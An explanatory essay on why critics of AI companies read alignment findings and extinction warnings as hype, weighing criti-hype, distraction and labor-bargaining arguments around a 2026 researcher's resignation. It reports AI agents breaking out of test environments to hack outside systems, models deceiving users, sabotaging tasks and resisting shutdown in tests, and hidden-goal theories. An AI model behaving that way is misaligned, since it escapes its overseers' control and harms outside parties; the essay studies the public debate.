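# Why Critics of AI Companies Read Alignment Findings as Hype or Self-Promotion

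## The findings, the companies and their critics

Companies that train and sell the most capable general AI models publish research on how those models misbehave. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have reported models that deceive users, sabotage tasks or escape the controls around them. Many technology critics, labor organizations and open-source developers think that these reports, and the warnings of catastrophe that often accompany them, serve the companies' own interests, an interpretation called here the hype reading. Whether and how far the hype reading is right matters to legislators and the public, who have few other sources on what unreleased models do.

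### The resignation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and self-improving AI would design its own successors. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

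Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against the competitive pressure around it, but not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

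Resignations of this kind had happened before, but this one drew public agreement from a senior colleague who stayed. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. TechSpot reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and worried about later systems that might emerge once AI improves itself, a qualification missing from his much-quoted post.

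By September 10, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others did not*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centers in the meantime, and notes that a large audience is not evidence that a claim is true.

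Coxon had little standing inside the company. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months, while Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) put it at about six weeks, or a few months at most. Anthropic's staff receive their shares only after six months, so he left with none, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. His announcement was planned. Gizmodo noted in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted.

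The timing drew as much comment as the content. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering (IPO) at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). The listing slipped from October to November. Anthropic began trading on November 19 at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026) and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

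Many politicians took the warning at face value. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* collected the first reactions in Congress. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually argues for outpacing China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology needed guardrails. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, who was already calling for a ban on superintelligence, convened colleagues for a briefing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning, but he was hardly neutral. His department was then moving the last of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

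Many commentators, by contrast, saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", as Axios put it in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Within weeks, several critics had published essays treating the whole affair as a sales pitch.

### What an alignment finding is

An alignment finding is a research result about whether an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model a goal, some tools and a staged situation in which misbehavior would help it reach the goal. They run the scenario many times and count how often the model misbehaves. The resulting rate applies to the test conditions and does not show how often the same thing happens in ordinary use.

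Other findings turn up by accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring. The models were being tested for hacking ability at the time, so the meaning of the incidents is open to argument. A model that breaks the rules during a hacking exercise may be pursuing its assigned goal by unapproved means rather than a goal of its own. That is still a fault, and in these incidents it affected outside companies.

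A finding has usually been retold several times before most people hear of it. Researchers write a paper with the method, the rates and the limitations. The company posts a shorter version on its blog under a headline. If the tests concern a new model, the results also go into its system card, the long document of test results and known risks that a company publishes at release. Reporters work from these texts, and people on forums such as Reddit discuss the news story, or just its title. Conditions and caveats tend to drop out along the way, so readers may hear that an AI "tried to escape" when the paper reported a rate in a contrived scenario. Anyone who distrusts the company faces a further difficulty, because the company itself wrote the paper, the blog post and the system card, and the first outsider to comment is often a journalist who has only those documents to go on.

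### Results, forecasts and demands

Coxon's post did not come by this route and contained no finding. People arguing about it in public still conflated an experimental result, a forecast of catastrophe and a policy demand, which each need a different kind of evidence.

The summer's breakouts are results, so one can ask whether they happened, what instructions the models had and whether outsiders can examine the logs. Hubinger's 10% is a personal forecast about systems that do not yet exist, and no test of a present model could confirm it. Other specialists have given similar numbers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when asked about losing control of advanced systems. The survey shows how widespread the worry is, but its respondents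 were also giving judgments rather than measurements.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Sanders responded to the post by promising, on X, legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had made a milder demand, signing a letter that called for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Whether either demand is wise depends on what a law could enforce, what other countries would do and how much risk people will accept for the benefits. A forecast alone cannot settle that. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, agree about the danger, but one quit and the other stayed.

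The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" without proof, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Forlini, who reports both remarks, largely agreed. The objection is fair when applied to the post, whose central sentence was about what people in the industry believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people hold this belief, but it could still be mistaken. The objection does not apply to the breakouts, which the companies had already disclosed. Someone may accept those incidents as real and still think extinction far-fetched, or take the forecast seriously and still oppose a ban.

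### Three communities of critics

Technology critics are the scholars, journalists, essayists and campaigners who study the power of the technology industry and write against its abuses. They criticize AI companies mostly for harms that AI is said to cause already. Tenbarge lists pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. Jones (2026) cites copyright theft in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Critics also remember past predictions by technology executives that did not come true.

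Labor organizations include unions, professional guilds and allied advocacy groups. They bargain over how employers introduce AI into the workplace and lobby for laws on layoffs, automated management and surveillance. They object that AI companies threaten their members' jobs and, in the creative trades, train models on members' writing, images and voices without consent or pay.

Open-source developers write software that anyone may inspect, change and share. In AI, many of them build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They object to companies that keep their own models closed while describing AI as too dangerous to release openly, because licensing or liability rules based on that description would most burden people who give models away. They also have a direct stake in the summer's incidents, because OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face,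 the company on whose site many of them publish their models.

The three groups overlap, since a screenwriter can be both a union member and a published critic of AI. They also disagree, particularly about copyright. Many open-weight models were trained on the same kind of scraped text and images that the creative unions want payment for, so a copyright rule the unions support may worry programmers who use those models.

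People can be hostile to AI companies without accepting the hype reading, and many members of all three communities do not share it. Two left-wing outlets covered the same resignation in opposite ways. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, reported it for Britain's Novara Media as a serious warning and did not suggest a marketing motive. A week later the American magazine Jacobin published Richard Seymour's essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Scherer (2026), in *Block the IPO*, wanted regulators to stop Anthropic's share sale because he distrusted its accounts, and set aside the question of whether its warnings were "stealth marketing". Scherer also describes a letter in which New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, took the company's statements about the danger seriously and gave them as his reason for asking it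 to pause the sale.

### Four versions of the hype reading

People who call a warning hype may mean that it is deliberate deception, a sincere belief that happens to help sales, a distraction, or an attempt at regulatory capture. Only deception requires the speaker to be lying, and the other charges could all apply to a true finding. For example, a model that really broke out of its test environment may make excellent advertising.

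Deliberate deception means that people at the company say things they do not believe, or arrange experiments to produce alarming results, to raise the value of the business. Tenbarge comes close to alleging this when she writes of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". This version of the criticism is the easiest to refute in a particular case, and Coxon's forgone shares are evidence against it in his. For the company as a whole, the investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, proposed that if Anthropic is honest, the risk of catastrophe should appear in its share prospectus. An entry there would prove little about belief, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but an omission would be hard to explain.

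In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI help sell it, "intentional or not". He grants that the risks may be real and that the people describing them may mean it. His reasoning is that a company worth a trillion dollars needs to be selling something of enormous power, and to investors and customers nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Evidence of sincerity therefore doesn't refute his argument. Testing it would require finding out whether warnings attract buyers and shareholders or frighten them off.

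According to the distraction argument, talk of future extinction draws journalists, legislators and money away from present harms, and could do so even if the company gained nothing by it. Seymour makes this charge in Jacobin, along with the charge of salesmanship. The argument depends on the two kinds of worry competing. The September episode gives some reason to doubt that they do. Lichtenberg thinks anger over data centers and electricity prices had prepared the audience for Coxon's warning, and if so, the older worry made people more receptive to the newer one. But that is one journalist's explanation of one week, and it is little evidence of where legislators' time went afterwards.

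Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out rivals. The best-known accuser, David Sacks, belongs to none of the three communities. In October 2025 Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups, and he repeated the accusation the following August, after leaving the post (Fortune, 2026). Many open-source developers share his fear of rules that only a large company can afford to follow. Unions that want stricter AI laws can accept the same accusation but conclude instead that the companies should have less say in writing the rules.

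## Technology critics: danger as advertising and distraction

### Criti-hype before AI

Many of September's critical essays use an argument that predates the present alarm about AI and began as a complaint about critics. In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay on Medium titled *You're Doing It Wrong*. In it he coined the word "criti-hype", and Jacobin quotes his definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

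Vinsel argued that companies exaggerate what their products can do to attract investors and customers. Critics then accept the exaggerated claims without asking whether the technology works, and call it dangerous instead of miraculous. This gives the critics an urgent subject that brings them readers and grants, and it gives the company an apparent enemy's testimony that its product is as powerful as advertised. Duller problems that already exist get less attention. Here Vinsel drew on the historian David Brock, who contrasted "wishful worries", about problems that only a far better technology could cause, with "actual agonies".

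His examples included claims about social media's power over minds. The documentary *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* described platforms that could predict and steer what people do, although there was little evidence that targeted advertising has such power. In *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, published on Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow applied the idea to a speech by Barack Obama. Doctorow agreed with Obama that the big platforms were at the center of the rise in conspiratorial thinking. But he thought Obama was wrong to blame "the algorithm", because people who say that platforms brainwash users with machine learning are repeating the platforms' own boast.

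Warnings that a technology is dangerously powerful can help sell it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's observation that alarm over disinformation "supports Facebook's sales pitch". An advertiser who reads that Facebook messages decided the Brexit vote would conclude that Facebook messages can persuade customers too.

In Vinsel's sense, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates the power it describes, a condition that people who use the word sometimes forget. Calling a warning about AI criti-hype therefore assumes that the companies overstate what their models can do, which critics still have to show.

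### How the argument moved to AI

Vinsel himself applied the argument to generative AI in 2023, advising managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* that technology bubbles are bad information environments in which companies feel pressure to invest early. He also discussed criti-hype on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Also in 2023, Brian Merchant, then a Los Angeles Times columnist, wrote about OpenAI that scaring off customers "isn't a concern when what you're selling is the fearsome power" of the service. Techdirt paired Merchant's remark with Bernstein's and concluded that "the paranoia is the marketing".

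Vinsel used "criti-hype" to accuse outsiders of being too credulous. Jones instead applies the term to companies, defining it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Outsiders can be too credulous without any commercial motive, but Jones's accusation implies one, so it needs evidence about what the companies want, or at least what they gain.

The two industries' customers also want different things, which weakens the analogy. Facebook's advertisers wanted to buy persuasion, the same power that frightened the public, but hardly anyone who pays for an AI model wants one that escapes control. A warning of catastrophe can therefore promote an AI product only indirectly, by suggesting a general ability that would also be useful for ordinary work.

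### Danger as advertising

Serazio jokes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Behind the joke is a serious argument about how people value something they cannot inspect. An AI company's worth depends mostly on what its future models will do. Investors cannot test those models, and most customers cannot judge even the present ones well, so they look for signals. When the people who build the technology say it might end civilization, they imply that it is far more powerful than office work requires. Listeners who dismiss most of that claim may still conclude that the product can handle their email. This effect does not depend on what the speaker intends.

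Serazio adds an economic reason why the pitch has become more frantic. The industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars, its business model is still speculative, and the bet pays off only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives. To win that adoption, the technology has to seem much better than just error-free. The technology writer Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, also connects the warnings to the IPOs that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing. He blames reporters who repeat whatever a chief executive says, and considers the resulting coverage free marketing. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the rogue-agent stories bring press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies do.

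Serazio's own research fits the advertising argument less well than he suggests. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI products and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he mentions offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies, so the companies use their paid advertising to reassure viewers rather than alarm them. Serazio could answer that commercials are meant for households and warnings for investors, but then his argument applies to a much smaller audience than the public.

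The inference from danger to usefulness is also weak, since something can be dangerous without being useful, as smallpox is. Businesses want reliable products, and a system that might seize power is not obviously reliable. The inference is even weaker for alignment findings than for forecasts of extinction. A forecast makes the product sound powerful, but a finding that a model deceived its user or sabotaged a task reports a defect in it. Such a finding can still impress readers, because deception takes some skill, but a company choosing its publicity freely would have easier ways to demonstrate skill. The advertising argument is strongest where a finding shows a striking ability, such as breaking into a computer system, and weakest where it shows a model misreporting its own work.

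Axios offered a less suspicious explanation of why the warnings sound like marketing. When a company says today's AI will transform people's lives, the claim doesn't match readers' own unremarkable experience. When it says tomorrow's AI will be far more powerful, readers ask why it is racing to build it. Staff at the large companies work with models weeks before the public sees them and with early training data on later models, so they may be describing progress that outsiders cannot observe. This explanation shows how an honest warning could sound false, but it doesn't help outsiders tell an honest warning from a dishonest one.

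### Whether a model can want anything

In his Jacobin essay, Seymour goes further than the others because he attacks the content of the warnings as well as their effect. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak "in good faith", but he denies that the systems they describe could have goals.

Seymour rejects the theory, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that training could produce a very capable machine with a goal its designers didn't intend. Under this theory, the goal would give the machine reasons to protect itself, gather resources and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act. Seymour writes that a large language model is a fixed function that runs each time someone uses it, with no inner life and no activity in between, and that it no more has goals than a thermostat does. Researchers who speak of a model's goals are adopting what philosophers call the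 intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that description predicts its behavior. Seymour accepts this as shorthand, but he thinks people are mistaken to treat the shorthand as a cause inside the machine that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. In his account, criti-hype relies on this mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories about an AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

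The objection helps readers judge alignment findings. A test may show that a model resists shutdown in some fraction of runs, but that result alone does not establish that the model has a lasting wish to survive, which would also affect its behavior in situations unlike the test. Researchers who infer such a wish from that rate need more evidence, and Seymour is right to ask for it.

Seymour draws too much from this, though. Whether a system has an inner life is a separate question from whether it behaves in ways nobody intended, and the second question is the one that matters to a company whose servers an AI agent has just entered. Calling a goal an "observed regular output" of engineering doesn't make it harmless, since even a thermostat with a faulty setting can burn out a boiler. Seymour also says that any goals a model had would be human purposes reflected in its design, but researchers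 run alignment tests because training can produce behavior that its designers did not choose. His argument makes it less credible that a model would turn a hidden ambition into a plan, but it doesn't undermine the test results.

Elsewhere in the essay, Seymour describes how danger serves the companies without advertising. People wonder why anyone would build a technology they expect to be catastrophic, and he answers that "the risk is the justification", since worse people will build it first if conscientious people hold back. This kind of fear helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought. The warning persuades the builders and their backers, whether or not customers hear it.

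### Doom trolling

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, objects to something different. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on the prospect of AI systems developing better ones. According to Newport's summary, reproduced in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), the report claims that AI could be moving closer to "autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and expresses hope that this will do "enormous good". Newport replied in a New York Times opinion piece and a post on his own site.

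In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a handsome report, with animated graphics, on its concern that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames. The imagined Ford regrets this possibility but can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport calls this way of talking "doom trolling" and finds it "morally indefensible". He objects that AI companies describe the consequences of their own product decisions as if they were forecasting the weather.

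He supports this by arguing that if the companies believe their products might cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the other laboratories. If they do not believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a small number of shareholders. In either case, he says, they should start behaving like ordinary consumer businesses by explaining the benefits of their tools and saying that they do not intend to cause catastrophe.

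The dilemma leaves out the position that many people at these companies say they hold, which is that a careful company does more good by staying in the race than by leaving it. Newport uses the carmaker comparison to mock this reasoning, which does deserve suspicion because it could excuse almost anything. But its truth depends on whether one company's withdrawal would slow the others, and ridicule can't settle that. The Ford comparison also weakens the advertising argument, since no carmaker would expect news of burning trucks to sell trucks. A commenter on the post pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their product posed a grave danger and concealed it. Newport's recommendation that AI companies talk like normal firms would be a poor one if normal firms in their position keep quiet.

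After Coxon's resignation Newport returned to the subject and made the point about choice much more concrete. The worrying systems, explains Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, are a particular kind of agent. An ordinary program sends a language model a description of a goal and the current state of affairs and asks what to do next. It carries out the answer, updates its record of the situation and asks again. Millions of developers use agents like this to write code without serious incident. In Newport's reconstruction the summer's hacking agents differed in four respects:

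- Their operators gave them hacking tools and information.
- The underlying model had lost the guardrails that make it refuse dangerous requests.
- Few checks, or none, limited which actions the program would carry out.
- The agents ran for long periods, sometimes for days, without supervision and with instructions never to give up.

Somebody chose each item on that list and could have chosen differently. This is a better argument than the one about Ford, and it can be made without doubting the incidents. It also answers part of Seymour's objection. A language model may be a fixed function with no activity between uses, but the program around it provides persistence, and a person states the goal in plain words.

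Newport is less convincing when he says that Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon such systems today "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". Customers value coding agents partly because they can work unattended for long stretches, so at least one of his four conditions is also a selling point. He has also changed his account of the companies' motives. In June, one of the two possibilities he offered was that they were spreading anxiety for profit. In September, he guessed that they had a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence and described them as acting "outside market interest". If the later guess is right, the warnings are mainly an expression of belief, and their value as advertising is incidental.

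Other critics share his impatience with claims of inevitability. In the Salon interview *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow argues that AI's dominance is not inevitable and that how people resist it matters. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed.

### Bender, Hanna and Gebru on responsibility

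The scholarly version of the critique focuses on responsibility. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In March 2023, she and her co-authors on that paper, including the linguist Emily Bender, responded with a statement to the open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and result from the actions of the people and corporations that deploy it. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Instead of a pause, they asked for rules requiring companies to disclose what data they train on and how their systems work.

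Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both assume an all-powerful AI is coming, and disagree only about whether to welcome it. Vinsel, whose reasoning is similar, interviewed Bender about her work in New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*.

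Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres added an engineering argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which also traces the field's ideology to eugenics. They argue that engineers can test a system for safety when its purpose and operating conditions have been specified. Artificial general intelligence, a system meant to do everything, has no such specification, so no set of tests could establish that it is safe. They conclude that companies should stop pursuing it and build systems with a defined purpose.

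Many people worried about extinction could agree with that last conclusion, and it shows that these scholars are far from thinking AI harmless. Their disagreement with alignment research is largely about whether to describe the AI or the company as the one acting. A headline reporting that an AI escaped leaves out the company that built the agent, equipped it and failed to contain it. Once the company is included, the summer's breakouts become a case of corporate negligence with identifiable victims, which is the kind of harm Gebru and Bender want regulators to pursue.

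### The distraction argument

A week after Seymour's essay, Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) listed present harms in health, education and war that, in these critics' view, extinction talk crowds out. On this view, exaggerating AI's abilities itself causes harm, because it encourages hospitals and armies to use systems that are not ready. *Generative AI is a societal disaster*, published in Marx's newsletter Disconnect, argues that the companies always placed the threat in a future superintelligence, while presenting current AI as "all sunshine and rainbows" with no reason to hold back.

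Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives this a history. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated decision-making. In December 1953 American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan their response to evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research, and other industries copied the tactic of sowing doubt. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, do something radically different by flooding public debate with possible future risks. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) claims that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that executives' talk of danger keeps regulators at bay. (Critics who suspect regulatory capture fear nearly the reverse, that the same talk will bring in rules which favor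 the largest firms.)

The distraction argument is often repeated but has received little scholarly attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that interviews and opinion pieces are full of criticism of the existential-risk view, but hardly any academic publications develop a systematic case against it. The paper aims to reconstruct and assess three popular arguments, including the distraction argument. Public remarks by critics including Gebru prompted the analysis.

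The distraction argument depends on four premises. The first is that talk of extinction absorbs a substantial amount of attention or money. The second is that the supply of attention and money is fixed, so any gain for extinction is a loss for present harms. The reception of Coxon's post already put this in some doubt. The third is that present harms deserve the attention more. Anyone who thinks extinction at all likely within a decade will dispute that, and could call present harms the distraction instead. The fourth is that the two concerns need different remedies. But disclosure rules of the sort Gebru and Bender asked for in 2023 would also help people who worry about loss of control, and where one law serves both purposes, there is little to compete over.

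The distraction argument is about which problems deserve attention. Even if its premises are all true, it gives no reason to disbelieve an alignment finding, though critics often present it alongside other arguments that would give such a reason.

### What the experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the premise about fixed supply on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read headlines about its benefits.

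Headlines about catastrophe made respondents more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe did. A large drop in concern about immediate harms would very probably have shown up in a sample of this size, so the simplest psychological form of the distraction argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or fraud, looks wrong.

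The critics can fairly answer that they were seldom talking about individuals' feelings. People filling in a questionnaire can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, a foundation has a budget, and a newspaper has one front page. Dangers could compete fiercely for all three even if members of the public could worry about one without worrying less about another. Studying people's reactions to a few headlines read in one sitting also reveals little about the effect of years of coverage.

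### Budgets, laws and newsrooms

Evidence about institutions is thinner and consists mostly of single cases. The most instructive is the European Union's AI Act. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating "impossible AI" (systems sold for tasks they cannot perform), discusses software that claims to read emotions from faces and voices. It recounts that early drafts of the Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper classes as a wishful worry. A law written against that danger would have missed many ordinary harms, such as a job applicant being rejected because a machine misread her expression. Advocates then pressed for attention to the software's actual uses, and the text shifted toward those uses.

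This supports the critics on one point, since an exaggerated danger did shape a draft law at the expense of real ones. But legislators corrected the emphasis when organized groups pushed them. The final Act addresses both concerns by banning most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and placing duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Nobody can say how much stronger the rules on present harms would have been if legislators had never heard of the larger danger.

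The critics' best evidence about money and access comes from the United States. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through an intermediary for AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told the reporter, Brendan Bordelon, that the network was steering lawmakers' attention toward the risk of extinction and away from problems such as bias. The placements show that concern about catastrophe had a well-funded route into Congress that many advocates on present harms lacked, but they don't show which bills or hearings were displaced as a result, as the critics' argument requires.

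Bernie Sanders is the example that most irritates these critics. In a May podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that the senator had hosted with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The podcast describes the event as a stage in Sanders's "descent into doomerism". Yet Sanders had come to the subject through present harms. His Senate staff published a report on AI and job losses in October 2025, and two months later he called for a moratorium on new data centers. His worry about existential risk seems to have added to these concerns rather than replaced them, much as it did among Hoes and Gilardi's respondents, though Sanders is an unusually energetic senator and may not be representative of Congress.

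The left-wing press divided over the question in September. In The Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had already complained that the left as a movement refused to take the technology seriously. The day before Zeteo published Marx's essay, it ran one on the opposite side by Nate Soares, an AI researcher who considers the threat real. Coxon's warning plainly did not stop these publications from covering present harms, and it gave their editors an occasion to commission articles about them. However, part of that space went to arguing about extinction, and nobody can know what the same writers would have investigated that month if Coxon had left quietly.

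## Labor organizations: who gains when AI is called unstoppable

Unions have their own reason to distrust predictions from AI companies, and it concerns bargaining more than advertising. When an executive says that AI will soon replace millions of workers, it can change what employers and employees each expect to win in a dispute over pay or staffing. Unlike the charge of criti-hype, this objection applies even if the prediction is not exaggerated.

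### Job forecasts at the bargaining table

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Some retellings, including *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), omit "entry-level", which makes the forecast much larger.

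Brian Merchant, who had made the advertising argument against OpenAI in 2023, replied to Amodei in *The "AI jobs apocalypse" is for the bosses* (2025), published in Merchant's newsletter, Blood in the Machine. He argued that forecasts of mass job loss serve employers by strengthening management in bargaining and giving it a reason for cuts it already wanted, whether or not the technology can do the work.

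The effect on bargaining depends on what workers believe. Suppose a group of workers earn $30 an hour and want $33. If they hold out, they may get the raise, or the employer may replace them with software, in which case their next jobs will pay $20. They could gain $3 an hour or lose $10, so holding out is worthwhile on average only if the chance of replacement is below 3 in 13, or about 23%. Workers who put the chance at 10% would hold out. If a run of alarming forecasts persuaded them that it was 30%, they would settle for the old wage, even though the software had not improved. The employer need not believe the forecasts or even mention them. Finding out how often this happens in real negotiations would take evidence from actual contracts.

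Companies also explain their layoffs to shareholders. An essay published by Common Dreams argues that many technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and are now cutting jobs and investing in AI to show investors that they are focused on growth, not because machines have directly taken over the work. A manager who attributes layoffs to AI also avoids admitting that the company hired badly. Mills Rodrigo reports that employers have cited AI in the layoffs of tens of thousands of workers. That count doesn't show how many of those jobs were automated, because a company using AI as an excuse would give the same explanation as one that had automated the work.

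Frightening forecasts can also help unions. SAG-AFTRA, which represents film and television actors, held its longest strike in 2023, partly to win protections against AI replicas of its members, as Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood* recounts. Fear of replacement gave the actors a reason to stop work. Actors who thought the software would replace them whatever terms they accepted would gain nothing by settling.

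Much of the damage to labor therefore comes from the claim that nothing can stop the technology. A union can negotiate over how management uses a powerful machine, but not over an outcome that is already fixed. Union leaders tend to attack this claim directly. "We get to decide how we want to develop and implement this technology," Peter Finn, a vice president of the Teamsters, says in Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026). Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), called it a "corporate narrative" that technology should serve to cut jobs and raise profits. In April, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), leaders of many of the largest American unions joined Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs" and call for a rollout that puts workers in charge. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) centered its account of a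 Capitol Hill event with Sanders and other labor leaders on the question of who gets to decide.

### From job forecasts to alignment findings

The same companies, and sometimes the same people, produce both alignment findings and job forecasts. Mills Rodrigo writes that industry leaders like to predict that AI will end many occupations "alongside it curing cancer and killing us all". Anyone who has decided that the prediction about jobs helps employers will also be wary of the prediction that AI will kill everyone.

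The two kinds of prediction also appear together. Early in 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer claimed in a viral post that models could now write the code for their own successors, and warned of an upheaval "much, much bigger than Covid". As TheWrap's *The AI Jobs Apocalypse Isn’t Here Yet, But the Panic Is Real* recounts, the scientist Gary Marcus objected that Shumer offered no hard data, and Mashable argued that the AI industry had a "Chicken Little" problem.

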